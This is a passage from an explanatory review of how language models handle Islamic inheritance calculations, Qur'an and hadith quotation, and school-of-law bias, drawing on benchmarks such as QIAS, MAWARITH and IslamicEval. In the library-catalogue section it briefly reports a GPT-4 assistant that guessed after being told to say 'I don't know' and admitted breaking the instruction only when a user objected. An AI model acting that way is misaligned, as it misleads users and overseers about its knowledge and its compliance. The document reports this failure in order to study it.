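Legislation supports both columns. Article 15 of Egypt's inheritance law of 1943 divides an overcommitted estate in proportion to the fixed shares. Article 914 of Iran's Civil Code, which follows Ja'fari law, puts the shortfall on the daughter or daughters. Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues (2025), in *QIAS 2025*, also give the wife a ninth in a case with four daughters, since two or more daughters share the same two thirds. (The example uses money because Ja'fari law limits what a wife inherits from land.)

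Sunni jurists compare the heirs to creditors of a man who died owing more than he had, and reduce every share in proportion. Ja'fari jurists reply that God would not assign more than the whole of an estate. They place the loss on the daughters because the Qur'an lowers a spouse's or parent's share to a stated minimum when there are children, but sets no minimum for daughters, who divide the remainder with their brothers if they have any.

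### Mistakes that leave the total intact

If a model overlooks the father, the other fixed shares come to 23/24, and it will return the surplus to the mother and daughters. The wife then receives 54,000 dollars, the mother 75,600 and the daughters 302,400. These amounts add up to the full 432,000, so checking the total won't reveal that the father has lost his 64,000.

Errors in later steps can be just as hard to notice. A model might give the wife a quarter, which is the share of a childless man's widow. Scaling turns that into 6/30, or 86,400 dollars, and the total again comes out right. If the model instead skips the scaling and gives the daughters what is left after the other heirs are paid, they get 234,000 dollars, which happens by accident to be the correct Ja'fari division. In the last step, it might report 256,000 dollars for each daughter instead of 128,000.

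Under the majority view, relatives who are blocked from inheriting can still reduce another heir's share, which is easy to miss. *MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man survived by both parents and four half-sisters on his mother's side. The father blocks the half-sisters, but their existence still lowers the mother's share from a third to a sixth. Some models correctly excluded the half-sisters but gave the mother a third.

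A model can also give the correct share for the wrong reason. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025), by some of the same researchers, describes a man survived by his mother, his wife and several siblings. The Qatari model Fanar correctly gave the mother a sixth, but explained that this was because the man had children. He had none, and her share was reduced because he had several siblings. If the question had been about the wife, the same error would have given her an eighth instead of a quarter.

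The researchers checked explanations the models gave for correct answers and found misreadings or legal errors in 27.5% of ALLaM's, 32.5% of Fanar's and 47% of Llama 3's. Gemini 2.5's explanations were consistently sound. A high score on final answers is therefore weaker evidence of a grasp of the law for a weak model than for a strong one.

### QIAS 2025

QIAS is a competition in which teams build systems to answer questions in Islamic studies. The 2025 inheritance round used 22,000 multiple-choice questions in Arabic, each with six options. The organisers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write 10,446 of them from fatwas on the website IslamWeb, and four experts reviewed these. The organisers generated the other 11,554 with an online inheritance calculator. Teams could train on 20,000 questions, and the final test had 1,000.

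*Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2025) reproduces a question that asks how many portions a wife receives when her husband leaves her, his father, three daughters, his mother's mother and 25 other relatives. The father blocks all 25 from inheriting, and the fixed shares again come to 27/24. The three daughters cannot split their 16 portions evenly, so the traditional method multiplies everything by three, giving the wife nine of 81 portions. This is still a ninth of the estate, but a model that stops at 3/27 will not find its answer among the options.

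The winning team trained a four-billion-parameter model on classical inheritance texts and the competition's questions, and it scored 97.2%. A combination of three much larger commercial models came third with 92.7%. The result shows how much training on similar questions helps, but the small model may do less well when a family describes its situation in its own words.

Models without special training varied widely in accuracy. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* reports that, on the 1,000 questions set aside for development, OpenAI's o3 scored 93.4% and Gemini 2.5 scored 90.6%, while ALLaM, Fanar, Llama 3 and Mistral all scored below 50%. GPT-4.5, which does not work through long intermediate reasoning, fell from 86.8% on the easier half to 61.2% on the harder half, while o3, which does, fell by only two points. *Fanar-Sadiq* reports that in a later run GPT-5 scored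 93.0% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.5%.

Some of the strong models' remaining errors were mistakes of law that better arithmetic would not fix. Gemini 2.5 justified its answer with Shafi'i law when the question asked for the Maliki rule on an heir of indeterminate sex. It also erred on the case of a son who became a Muslim after his Christian father died. Difference of religion normally bars inheritance, but both were Christian when the father died, so the son inherits.

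### MAWARITH and scoring by stages

MAWARITH contains 12,500 Arabic inheritance cases, 12,000 for training and 500 for testing. A model must produce the whole calculation, with no answer options to choose from. Bouchekif and colleagues generated the families and shares with a calculator and rewrote each case as an ordinary question. Two experts added the legal reasons and detailed working, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the wording uniform. The experts then checked the more complex cases by hand.

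The scoring system, MIR-E, gives separate marks between 0 and 1 for four parts of the answer:

MIR-E = 0.3 × heirs + 0.3 × fixed shares + 0.1 × adjustment + 0.3 × final division

A model earns the adjustment mark by naming the right type (none, *'awl* or *radd*), but only if its heirs and fixed shares are all correct. The heirs mark is twice the number of correctly named types of heir, divided by the sum of the number of types in the reference answer and the number in the model's answer. Wrong head counts reduce the heirs mark further.

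In the worked case, an answer that omits the father names three of the four types of heir, which gives 2 × 3 / (4 + 3) = 0.86. Three of the four fixed shares are right, for 0.75. The adjustment and final division earn nothing, so the total is

0.3 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.48

An answer in which nobody receives the right amount thus gets nearly half the marks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.901, but it got the heirs, fixed shares and adjustment all correct in only 372 of the 500 test cases (74%). MIR-E helps locate errors, but a family needs every stage to be right.

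The calculation above assumes that the scorer checks amounts strictly. The paper describes shares as numbers between 0 and 1 and allows a difference of 0.1. Taken literally, this would accept an eighth in place of a ninth, and every other unscaled share in the worked case. But the reference solutions also give percentages, so the intended tolerance may be a tenth of a percentage point, which would catch these errors.

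The five other models scored between 0.328 and 0.437. They most often failed at the first step, by counting relatives as heirs when a closer relative should have blocked them. Llama, for instance, sometimes gave shares to brothers and uncles although the dead man had a son. Some models also misread Arabic kinship terms, turning "four daughters of a son's son" into four granddaughters and an extra son.

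When the models identified the heirs correctly, Gemini scored 0.977 on fixed shares, while four of the weaker models scored between 0.53 and 0.73. Gemini then chose the wrong type of adjustment in one of 373 cases. However, only 44 of the 500 test cases needed any adjustment, so MAWARITH provides little evidence of how reliably models handle families like the one in the worked case.

### QIAS 2026

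The 2026 competition used MAWARITH's cases and scoring. Sixteen teams took part in the final phase, which ran from 10 to 15 March, according to the QIAS 2026 website. Bouchekif, Eltanbouly and colleagues (2026), in *QIAS 2026*, list these leading results:

| Team | Method | MIR-E |
|---|---|---|
| CVPD | Model with a search over solved cases | 0.935 |
| Simplicity | Model extracts the heirs, fixed program computes | 0.931 |
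| KMS | Prompting alone | 0.916 |
| QU-NLP | Small model trained on fatwas and inheritance cases | 0.907 |
| PSL | Prompting alone | 0.898 |
| AGS-KSU | Prompting GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.84 |

The winning system also depended on a fixed program, though at an earlier stage. Swaileh, Zighem and colleagues (2026), in *CVPD at QIAS 2026*, used one to generate about 100,000 different families and calculate their inheritance shares. For each new question, their system found similar solved cases and gave them to a nine-billion-parameter model as examples. Without these examples, the model scored 0.347 on the development questions. Of the full system's remaining errors, 42% concerned blocking, 31% arithmetic with fractions, 18% *'awl* and 9% the format of the answer.

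Surprisingly, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored below the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts differed, and the scorer accepts only a strict output format, so the gap may not reflect a difference in knowledge of the law. Newer models will probably do better. Because the cases are public, anyone can test those models on them, but developers may also have trained later models on the cases.

Every reference answer follows the majority Sunni opinion. In the worked case, a model would therefore get full marks for giving a Twelver widow a ninth and lose marks for giving her the eighth she is due under Twelver law. The organisers left out unborn heirs, missing persons and estates in which an heir dies before the division, but plan to include them in a later round.

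### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

Simplicity uses a language model to turn a description of the family into a list of heirs, and a fixed program then applies the inheritance rules. Programmers wrote such programs long before chatbots existed, and the language model is the new part. This method makes oversight easier because a jurist can check the program's rules once.

The calculator in *Fanar-Sadiq* works this way and takes up to 27 inputs describing the family. Where the Sunni schools disagree, for instance over whether a spouse may share in a surplus, it shows the results side by side.

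Its developers compared its answers with 883 published fatwas, using GPT-5 to judge whether the shares matched, and found a match in 90.8% of cases. In a second run, which used a different setup to extract the facts and judge the results, 84.5% matched. A fixed program gives the same output for the same input, so most of that gap probably comes from the language models used for extraction and judging.

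The full system did worse on the QIAS 2025 questions, scoring 72.2%. Its developers suggest that it often computed the right shares but then picked the wrong option. The system must also detect when to use its calculator, and it classified 90.1% of the 705 sampled queries correctly. On MAWARITH it scored only 0.368. Bouchekif and colleagues describe it as looking up rules in reference books, so it may not have used the calculator.

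Even a perfect program depends on what the user tells it. A daughter who asks about her father's estate may not mention her grandfather, because she doesn't expect him to inherit from his son. The program would then produce the faulty division described earlier, even though it calculated every fraction correctly for the heirs she listed. A form with a question about each close relative would prevent this better than a chat in which the user decides what to include.

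Debts are just as easy to miss. Many marriage contracts entitle the wife to a dower, part of which is not due until death or divorce. If the man in the worked case still owed his wife 108,000 dollars of it, she would collect that first and then a ninth of the remaining 324,000. Under Sunni law she should receive 144,000 in all, but a calculator that left out the dower would give her 48,000.

Applying the wrong school's rules can matter even more. In one sample question from *QIAS 2025*, a man leaves a wife, two daughters, a full brother and 12,000 dirhams. The answer marked correct gives the wife 1,500, the daughters 8,000 and the brother 2,500. In Ja'fari (Twelver Shia) law, daughters exclude a brother, so they would take 10,500 and he would get nothing. The calculator in *Fanar-Sadiq* covers only Sunni law, so a Twelver family would need a different one.

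The system has a similar calculator for zakat, the yearly alms that Muslims with enough wealth must pay. The rate on money is 2.5%, so the arithmetic is simple, but the result still depends on which rulings the program uses. It sets the minimum taxable wealth at the value of 85 grams of gold or 595 grams of silver, whichever is lower. If gold cost 100 dollars a gram and silver cost 2 dollars, the thresholds would be 8,500 and 1,190 dollars. Someone with 5,000 dollars in savings would owe 125 dollars under the silver standard and nothing under the gold standard.

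The developers chose the lower threshold so that more people pay and the poor receive more. Their program also subtracts debts before comparing a person's wealth with the threshold, but in the standard Shafi'i view debts do not reduce zakat. A Shafi'i who enters a large loan may therefore get the answer that he owes nothing when his own school requires him to pay.

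## Invented verses, hadith and citations

A verse of the Qur'an is easy to check because a grader can compare it with a fixed text. Hadith are harder because the collections fill many volumes and often preserve one report in several wordings. Jurists' opinions are harder still because writers usually paraphrase them. Chatbots get all three wrong. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a paper on a competition to detect such errors, points out that an answer can be right on the main point and still contain a false verse number, quotation or attribution.

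### Kinds of false citation

| Error | Illustration | How predicting the next word leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Misquoted verse | Verse 2:153 ends "God is with the patient", but the model writes "God is with the God-fearing" | Verse 2:194 ends that way, so both endings are likely after "God is with" |
| Misnumbered verse | The verse on ablution, 5:6, appears as 4:43 | Both verses deal with washing before prayer, and either number looks right |
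| Hadith that does not exist | A saying of the Prophet about vaccines | The model has learnt the style of hadith and can apply it to any subject |
| Real hadith, wrong collection or grade | "The most hateful permitted thing to God is divorce" as an authentic report from al-Bukhari. It is in Abu Dawud's collection, and many scholars grade it weak | Al-Bukhari is the most famous collector, so his name often follows a hadith |
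| Opinion credited to the wrong scholar | A view of the Maliki jurist Ibn Rushd (died 1126) credited to his grandson, the philosopher Averroes | Both men were jurists in Cordoba, and Arabic texts call both Ibn Rushd |
| Book or page that does not exist | A real jurist's name with an invented title and page | Classical titles follow set patterns, and any number can pass for a page |

A chatbot is more likely to quote the Qur'an's short opening chapter correctly than a hadith that few people cite. *The Illusion of Knowledge* (El Ganadi, 2026) gives a visual example of this pattern in manuscript pages that Google's Gemini drew in March 2026. Gemini reproduced the opening formula, "In the name of God, the Merciful, the Compassionate", correctly or nearly so, but most of the text around it was letter shapes that form no words. The formula appears at the top of a great many pages, while the rest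 of the text differs from page to page.

Models can also learn falsehoods that are repeated often in their training text. "Love of one's homeland is part of faith" circulates widely as a saying of the Prophet, although hadith scholars class it as a forgery. A model that repeats it is reproducing its training text accurately. Asking a model the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree can reveal inventions, but Mouhoub notes that this works less well for entrenched falsehoods, because the model gives the same answer each time.

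### Why hadith scholars treat forgery as grave

Muslims began to demand an isnad, or chain of narrators, partly because people were forging hadith to support political factions or enliven sermons. Scholars vetted each narrator and compared what different students reported from the same teacher. If a report's only chain ran through a known liar, they classed it as a forgery.

In a hadith that many of his companions transmitted, the Prophet warns that anyone who deliberately lies about him should expect a place in hell. In another, he says that anyone who passes on a report they believe to be false is one of the liars. Fabrication is also serious because jurists derive duties from authentic hadith, so an invented hadith can impose a duty that God never imposed or remove one that he did.

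El Ganadi observes that an isnad exists to let people check how a report was transmitted, while a language model does not preserve the sources of what it generates. A model that has learnt "Malik, from Nafi', from Ibn Umar", which is among the most admired chains in the literature, can put it in front of any sentence. This fabricates the evidence as well as the claim, and it is most likely to mislead readers who know enough to respect the chain.

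A model has no intention to deceive, so the warning about deliberate lies does not fit it well. But hadith critics also rejected reports from honest people with poor memories, because their good faith did not show that the Prophet had said the words. By that standard, a hadith that rests only on a chatbot's output has no value as evidence until someone finds it in a book.

### How often models misquoted in 2025

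*IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to find and correct false quotations, and provides the largest set of expert-checked quotations. The organisers asked six systems 251 questions in Arabic and requested evidence from the Qur'an and hadith. Specialists in Islamic studies marked each quotation as correct or incorrect, and supplied the right text where they could identify it.

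| System | Verses quoted | Correct | Hadith quoted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 1,104 | 84% | 654 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B, adapted by the Fanar team | 548 | 65% | 372 | 38% |
| Adapted Gemma 2 9B with retrieval | 1,634 | 82% | 467 | 63% |
| Jais 13B | 151 | 42% | 83 | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 379 | 7% | 55 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 797 | 5% | 564 | 0.5% |

Llama quoted 564 hadith, three of them correctly. ALLaM did far better but still quoted 266 incorrect hadith, about one per answer. Every system did worse on hadith than on verses. Mubarak and colleagues attribute this to the size and variety of the hadith collections, compared with the short and standardised Qur'an.

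The marking was strict in that a single wrong vowel mark counted as an error, as did an incomplete verse or hadith, although preachers and jurists routinely quote parts of verses. It was also lenient, because the specialists did not check verse or hadith numbers or whether a quotation was relevant to the question. The table therefore does not show how many quotations the models invented outright.

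In the competition's correction round, the specialists could not match about two thirds of the incorrect quotations in the test set to any genuine text. The other third were inaccurate versions of real verses and hadith. These proportions depend on which models were tested, and the weakest models probably produced a large share of the inventions.

All six systems were small, and the leading models of 2026 almost certainly misquote much less. In one part of IslamicMMLU, a multiple-choice test by Abdelaal and colleagues, the model receives a chapter and verse number and has to pick the matching text. Some questions give a number beyond the end of the chapter, and the right answer is that no such verse exists. GPT-3.5 scored 26.6%, barely above guessing, GPT-4o scored 72.5%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 99.1%. The problem of misnumbered verses may thus be nearly solved for the best models, although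 picking a verse from four options is easier than quoting it from memory.

### A hallucination rate that counts every wrong answer

Elmahjub and colleagues tested leading models and report hallucination rates from 19% to 59% when the prompt included worked examples. Their scoring rule counts every wrong answer as hallucinated, so a model that puts a real book in the wrong century is marked the same way as one that makes up a jurist. The rates are therefore not the share of answers with an invented source.

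GPT-5's figures, which Kadous and colleagues reproduce, show the effect. It answered 13.7% of the questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of 21.3%. If every wrong answer counts as a hallucination, wrong answers make up nearly two thirds of that rate, and the remaining 7.6 points must come from answers that were at least partly right. Some of these may contain invented material, while others may resemble Claude's answer on the salam contract, which lost marks for adding two genuine Hanafi conditions that the answer key omitted.

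Some cells in the results tables also show fewer hallucinated answers than wrong ones, which should be impossible under the rule. The rates for individual tasks therefore warrant particular caution.

The test includes 267 questions that ask whether a named book discusses a topic and, if so, on which page. A separate count of false page numbers would directly measure how often models invent references. The count would have to allow for different printed editions, because page numbers can differ between, for example, a Cairo edition and a Beirut one.

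### Errors in a library catalogue

The Digital Maktaba project uses language models to help catalogue Arabic-script books at the Giorgio La Pira Library in Palermo. El Ganadi describes the errors its staff found but does not estimate how common they were. Several came from GPT-4 or other older models.

ChatGPT sorted works on jihad mainly under warfare and neglected the word's sense of inner spiritual struggle. El Ganadi attributes this to the amount of journalism and polemic in the training text. ChatGPT also divided Sirah, the biography of the Prophet, into "Sirah in Arabic", "Sirah in Persian" and "Sirah in Azerbaijani", although Islamic libraries have no tradition of dividing it by language. In a test with a fixed list of subjects, one model filed a passage mentioning Abu Bakr, Umar and Ali, three of the first four caliphs, under the subject of Christians living in Muslim lands. Another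 model replied partly in Chinese and added a subject that was not on the list.

The project also built an assistant on GPT-4 and told it to answer "I don't know" when it lacked information. It often guessed anyway and acknowledged breaking the instruction only after a user objected.

A false catalogue entry does more lasting damage than a false sentence in a chat, because other libraries and search programs copy it. A retrieval system that relied on the entry could give a chatbot the wrong book, and the chatbot would cite a real work for a subject the work does not cover.

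### Grading hadith

Most Muslims who receive a real hadith from a chatbot cannot judge its authenticity for themselves. Abdelaal and colleagues gave models four tasks on the six main Sunni collections: state a hadith's authenticity grade, name the collection it comes from, fill in a missing word and choose the chapter it belongs to.

| Model | Collection | Missing word | Chapter | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
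| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.4% | 95.8% | 96.9% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5 | 87.6% | 95.2% | 94.0% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 81.8% | 89.9% | 76.7% |
| Fanar-Sadiq | 62.8% | 97.6% | 83.7% | 47.4% |

Of the 26 models Abdelaal and colleagues tested, all but GPT-4 scored lowest on grading. Most scored highest on choosing the chapter, which contradicts their claim that this is the hardest task. OpenAI's models also show little progress on grading, since GPT-5 did slightly worse on it than the older GPT-4o.

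Even these scores are probably too high. The four possible grades were authentic, good, weak and fabricated, but the "fabricated" items were lines of Arabic poetry and not forged hadith. One sample item, "Associate with the boor, and he will treat you roughly", does not sound like the Prophet at all, whereas the forgeries that people actually share do. If a quarter of the items were poetry and Gemini 3 Flash recognised all of them, it graded about 77% of the real hadith correctly:

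(82.9 − 25) / 75 = 0.77

The same calculation gives GPT-5 about 68%.

The researchers also removed the isnad (chain of narrators) from every hadith so that narrators' names would not reveal the collection. This makes sense for the other tasks, but scholars grade a hadith largely by its isnad. Without it, a model can only recall a grade it has seen or guess from the wording and the name of the collection. The test therefore measures how well models remember scholars' verdicts, not whether they could assess an isnad. Scholars also disagree about many individual reports, so a chatbot that gives a grade should name the scholar who assigned it.

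### How a quotation checker works

A separate program can check quotations after a model has written its answer. The systems that teams built for IslamicEval 2025 differed in detail, but a full checker would work roughly like this:

1. **Find the quotations.** The program marks each passage that the answer presents as a verse or hadith.
2. **Remove harmless differences.** It strips punctuation and unifies variant spellings. It may also set vowel marks aside and compare them later.
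3. **Search for candidates.** It looks up the closest passages in a trusted copy of the Qur'an and the hadith collections.
4. **Compare the wording.** It measures how much of the quotation matches the best candidate.
5. **Check the reference.** It compares the verse number, or the collection and narrators, with the source.
6. **Act on the result.** It keeps the quotation, replaces it with the correct text, or removes it.

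The first step is harder than it sounds. One team trained its program on genuine texts set between stock phrases such as "God Almighty said" and "Narrated by al-Bukhari". It scored 66.97% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly marked text. The best system, which used an OpenAI model with a tool for running code, scored 90.06%. (El Ganadi gives the lower figure as the competition's highest, but it belongs to the team in fourth place.)

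The fourth step depends on how strict the comparison is. "God is with the patient", from verse 2:153, has four words in Arabic. If a model changes the last one to "the grateful", three of the four still match, and a checker that accepts a 70% match will miss the error. The team with the best checking score therefore required verses to match word for word, but was more lenient with hadith. Even word-for-word matching would miss a change to "the God-fearing", because the phrase would then match the end of verse 2:194. Only a comparison with the whole of verse 2:153 would reveal the mistake.

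That team judged 89.82% of the quotations correctly. A program that accepted everything would have scored 70%, because 30% of the test quotations were false. If a checker were right nine times in ten about both genuine and false quotations, then out of 100 quotations with the same mix it would approve three of the 30 false ones and flag seven of the 70 genuine ones. About 5% of the quotations it approved would be false, and about a fifth of those it flagged would be genuine.

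Correcting errors was much harder than finding them. The best team got 68.18% right, while a program that marked every error as uncorrectable would have scored 67.52%. A wrong correction can also do harm. If the program replaces an invented hadith with the nearest real one, the user sees an authentic text beside a ruling that may have nothing to do with it. Mouhoub argues that when no evidence is found, the proper correction may be to say so.

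In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin collected seven model outputs for each quotation and withheld a correction when the outputs disagreed too much. On the competition's development data, this method left 44% of the cases undecided and got 94% of the rest right, so it settled about 53% of all cases correctly. The undecided cases would be left to a person. The result isn't directly comparable with the 68.18%, which comes from a different set of questions.

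The result of a check depends on the reference texts as well as the method. The specialists in IslamicEval checked hadith against the six Sunni collections. A checker that searched only those books would flag an accurate quotation from *al-Kafi*, the best-known Twelver Shi'i collection, as invented.

The competition's second edition covers citations in more detail. IslamicEval's *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* divides them into verses, hadith texts, isnads (chains of narrators) and claimed sources. Under the rules for subtask 2, teams judge an isnad or source only if the text attached to it is correct. This is reasonable, because an invented hadith has no correct isnad, but the scores will not measure how often models attach a famous isnad to an invented saying.

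### When the quotation is genuine

A checker compares strings of words, so it can't verify that a verse supports the ruling beside it. Verse 107:4 reads "So woe to those who pray". A chatbot could quote it in full, with the right number, as a warning against prayer. The next verse limits the warning to people who are heedless of their prayer.

Legal examples are harder to spot. Verse 4:43 forbids believers to approach prayer while drunk. Read alone, it seems to allow drinking at other times, but jurists hold that verse 5:90, which came later, forbids wine altogether. An answer that quoted only 4:43 and concluded that a Muslim may drink after the night prayer would pass every step of the check. To catch the error, a program would need data on the order in which the verses came and how jurists have read them together.

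Some programs are designed to test whether a quoted text logically implies the claim it accompanies. Mouhoub considers this useful but insufficient for Islamic law, where a ruling often depends on several texts and a method for reconciling them. The second edition of IslamicEval has a task on whether a citation is relevant to the question (Magdy, 2026, *Call for Participation*). A relevance check would catch a verse about fasting in an answer about divorce, but not the misuse of verse 4:43 in an answer about wine, because that verse is relevant to the question.

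A false ruling may also come with no quotation. For example, ChatGPT advised washing the knees during ablution, which is an invented practice. A checker that looked only for false verses and hadith would have missed it.

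## Which school a model follows when none is named

A chatbot can quote real texts and state a real ruling that is still wrong for the person who asked, because it belongs to another school. The model may be less accurate on the user's school than on others. It may show madhhab bias, giving one school's ruling when the user has named none. Or it may favour lenient or strict answers regardless of school. These faults can occur separately, so each needs its own test.

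### How well models know each school

Atif and colleagues told each model which school to follow, so differences between schools in their results reflect the model's knowledge of each school rather than a default preference. In English, GPT-4o gave fully correct answers to 56% of the questions on Hanafi law and 37% of those on Maliki law. Abdelaal and colleagues also break down their multiple-choice results by school, and in their test GPT-4o did not do better on Hanafi law.

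| Model and type of question | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, written answers, English | 56% | 37% | 41% | 49% |
| GPT-4o, written answers, Arabic | 30% | 26% | 29% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, multiple choice, Arabic | 75.9% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, written answers, English | 50% | 34% | 36% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, written answers, Arabic | 31% | 17% | 28% | 26% |
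| Fanar, written answers, English | 35% | 35% | 42% | 35% |
| Fanar, written answers, Arabic | 31% | 23% | 28% | 29% |

With 120 questions per school, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 12 points, so GPT-4o's 19-point gap in English is probably real. In Atif and colleagues' own table, Gemini 2.0 Flash did 16 points better on Hanafi than on Maliki law in English and 14 points better in Arabic, which contradicts their statement that it shows no such disparity.

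They suggest that the web has more Hanafi material, and name IslamQA.org as a likely source. That site collects answers mostly from Hanafi muftis, many of whom write in English for Muslims of South Asian descent. (It is a different site from IslamQA.info, which the Saudi-based scholar Muhammad Salih al-Munajjid runs.) If Hanafi fatwas are especially common in English, that would explain why GPT-4o's lead nearly disappears when the questions are in Arabic.

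The answer key might also favour the Hanafi school. The research team knew Hanafi law best and corrected several mistakes it noticed, so the Hanafi reference answers may contain fewer errors than the others. But the English and Arabic versions use the same reference answers, so more accurate Hanafi answers should have helped GPT-4o about equally in both and cannot explain most of the English lead.

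In the multiple-choice test, GPT-4o did best on Hanbali law and worst on Hanafi law, with a difference of eight points. Judging from the percentages, each school had roughly 180 to 200 questions, so the difference could just about be chance. Together, the two tests support only the conclusion that in 2025 GPT-4o wrote more accurately about Hanafi than about Maliki law in English. They don't show that chatbots in general are most accurate on Hanafi law.

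A test can also favour one school through its choice of books. Gaben and colleagues drew their jurisprudence questions from six works, all by Shafi'i authors, including al-Nawawi's standard manual and a modern textbook with the school's name in its title. The team does not claim to cover every school, but a high score on these questions shows knowledge of Shafi'i law in particular. If a question doesn't name a school, a model could lose the mark for giving a ruling that every Hanafi jurist would accept.

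### Eight hundred questions with no wrong answer

To find out which school a model prefers, Abdelaal and colleagues wrote 800 questions that mention no school. The four options for each question are the rulings of the four Sunni schools, unlabeled and in random order. A model with no preference should choose each school about 25% of the time.

The researchers measured the distance from an even split with a chi-squared test:

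χ² = Σ (times chosen − 200)² / 200, summed over the four schools

For a single model, a value above 7.8 would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. With 26 models, one or two would probably exceed 7.8 by chance, so the researchers divided the 5% threshold by 26. This raises the cutoff to about 14.9.

The paper reports that Gemini 3 Flash split its choices almost evenly between the schools, with a chi-squared of 0.32. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time. The models specialised in Arabic leaned moderately towards the Hanafi school, choosing its ruling 32–33% of the time. The paper found that only Claude Opus 4.5 still showed a significant preference after the correction, with a chi-squared of 16.06.

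These figures can't all be right. If GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time, it did so 285 times. Its chi-squared is smallest if it divided the other 515 choices equally among the remaining schools, about 171.7 each:

(285 − 200)² / 200 + 3 × (171.7 − 200)² / 200 = 36.1 + 12.0 ≈ 48

That is three times the value for Claude Opus 4.5 and far above the threshold. Even a 32% share for one school implies a value of at least 21, so the Arabic models' Hanafi lean should also have counted as significant. Claude Opus 4.5's value of 16.06 means that it chose no school more than about 31% of the time. It would then be less biased than several models in which the paper reports no significant bias, although it is the only model the paper reports as significantly biased.

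Missing answers cannot explain the discrepancy. GPT-5.1's preference would fall below the threshold only if it had given fewer than about 250 usable replies, but it scored 81.5% on the other fiqh questions, which required the same one-letter format. More likely, someone ran the test on percentages instead of counts, which would make every value eight times too small. This is a guess, but it would reconcile the published numbers. If it is right, the true value for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 128, and that model may have chosen one school as often as 42% of the time. Whether or not the guess is right, GPT-5.1's preference for the Hanbali school is too large to be chance.

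### What a choice of option reveals

One of the sample questions concerns a previously married woman who wishes to marry without a guardian, normally her father or another close male relative. The options are:

- The marriage is valid, and the guardian may only object (Hanafi).
- It is invalid, and a guardian is required (Maliki).
- It is invalid, because the guardian is a pillar of the contract (Shafi'i).
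- It is void without a guardian (Hanbali).

Only the Hanafi option treats the marriage as valid, so a model that picks it gives a different ruling from the other three schools. The other options all treat the marriage as invalid, and a model's choice among them may depend only on wording. If it picks the Hanbali option, the test records a preference for that school, although the ruling would also be correct for a Maliki or Shafi'i woman.

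The four schools seldom reach four different rulings on a question of Islamic law. On the funeral prayer for an absent person, for instance, they split two against two. A better count would group the options by what they tell the user to do, and record a preference only where the rulings differ in practice. GPT-5.1's lean towards the Hanbali school might shrink a great deal under such a count, but no one can check this from the published totals.

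The one-letter format also forces a model to choose one ruling, whereas in ordinary use it might explain that the schools differ, or give one ruling and name its school. The 800 questions therefore show which ruling a model selects when it must pick one, but not how often it presents that ruling to the public as the only one. To measure that, researchers would have to ask open-ended questions and record whether each reply mentions a disagreement. They would also need to ask in several languages, since GPT-4o's results suggest that the school whose rulings a model gives most accurately can depend on the language.

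A balanced result is also ambiguous. The options are in random order, so a model that always answered "A" would choose each school about equally often. So would a model that followed the Hanafis on prayer, the Malikis on marriage, the Shafi'is on fasting and the Hanbalis on trade, if each subject had the same number of questions.

### Where a preference might come from

If training data caused the Arabic models' lean towards Hanafi rulings, texts from Egypt, Syria, Jordan and Iraq are a likelier source than the Gulf texts Abdelaal and colleagues suggest. They believe the Hanafi school predominates in the Gulf, but the Hanbali school is the main one in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The Maliki school has deep roots in Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and Oman's leading tradition is Ibadi, which is neither Sunni nor Shi'i. Hanafi law has a large place in Arabic legal writing mainly because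 the Ottoman Empire made it the official school. Courts in Egypt, Syria, Jordan and Iraq inherited it, and Egyptian judges still turn to Hanafi opinions where family legislation does not cover a question.

The Arabic models also did not lean towards the school on which they were most accurate. On questions that named a school, Fanar scored 67.5% for Hanafi law and between 76% and 79% for the other three. The related Fanar-Sadiq system also scored lowest on Hanafi law. A model can therefore default to a school's rulings even when it is less accurate on that school than on others.

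More accurate models tended to split their choices more evenly. The correlation between accuracy and bias was −0.38, so accuracy accounts for only about a seventh of the variation in bias. Abdelaal and colleagues conclude that better reasoning may naturally reduce the preference for one school. However, some high-scoring models still strongly favoured one school, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had the sixth- and eighth-highest overall scores of the 26 models.

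Another exception is the assistant Ansari, which led the public ranking in May 2026. Kadous and colleagues report that it leans towards the Shafi'i school on the 800 questions, but they do not say how strongly. Ansari is instructed to present the main positions fairly and not to declare one legitimate position definitively correct, but it could hardly follow those instructions on a test that accepts only a single letter as an answer.

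Ansari's method may contribute to this lean. Its instructions require direct evidence for anything it describes as obligatory or forbidden, and it searches the Qur'an and hadith more often than its fiqh encyclopedia. Moving straight from an authentic hadith to a ruling is closer to al-Shafi'i's reasoning than to Malik's or Abu Hanifa's. In the guardian case, a search would probably return the well-known report that there is no marriage without a guardian. Hanafi jurists know this report, but their reasons for not applying it to an adult woman are in their legal manuals. Nobody has yet tested whether this explains the lean.

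### Fourteen fatwas on yoga

Favoring lenient rulings is different from favoring one school, because no school is the most lenient on everything. The Hanafi school is more lenient about a woman marrying without a guardian, while the Shafi'i school is more lenient about wiping only a few hairs during ablution. A model that always preferred the easiest ruling would draw on all four schools, and its answers to the 800 questions might well show no bias toward any school.

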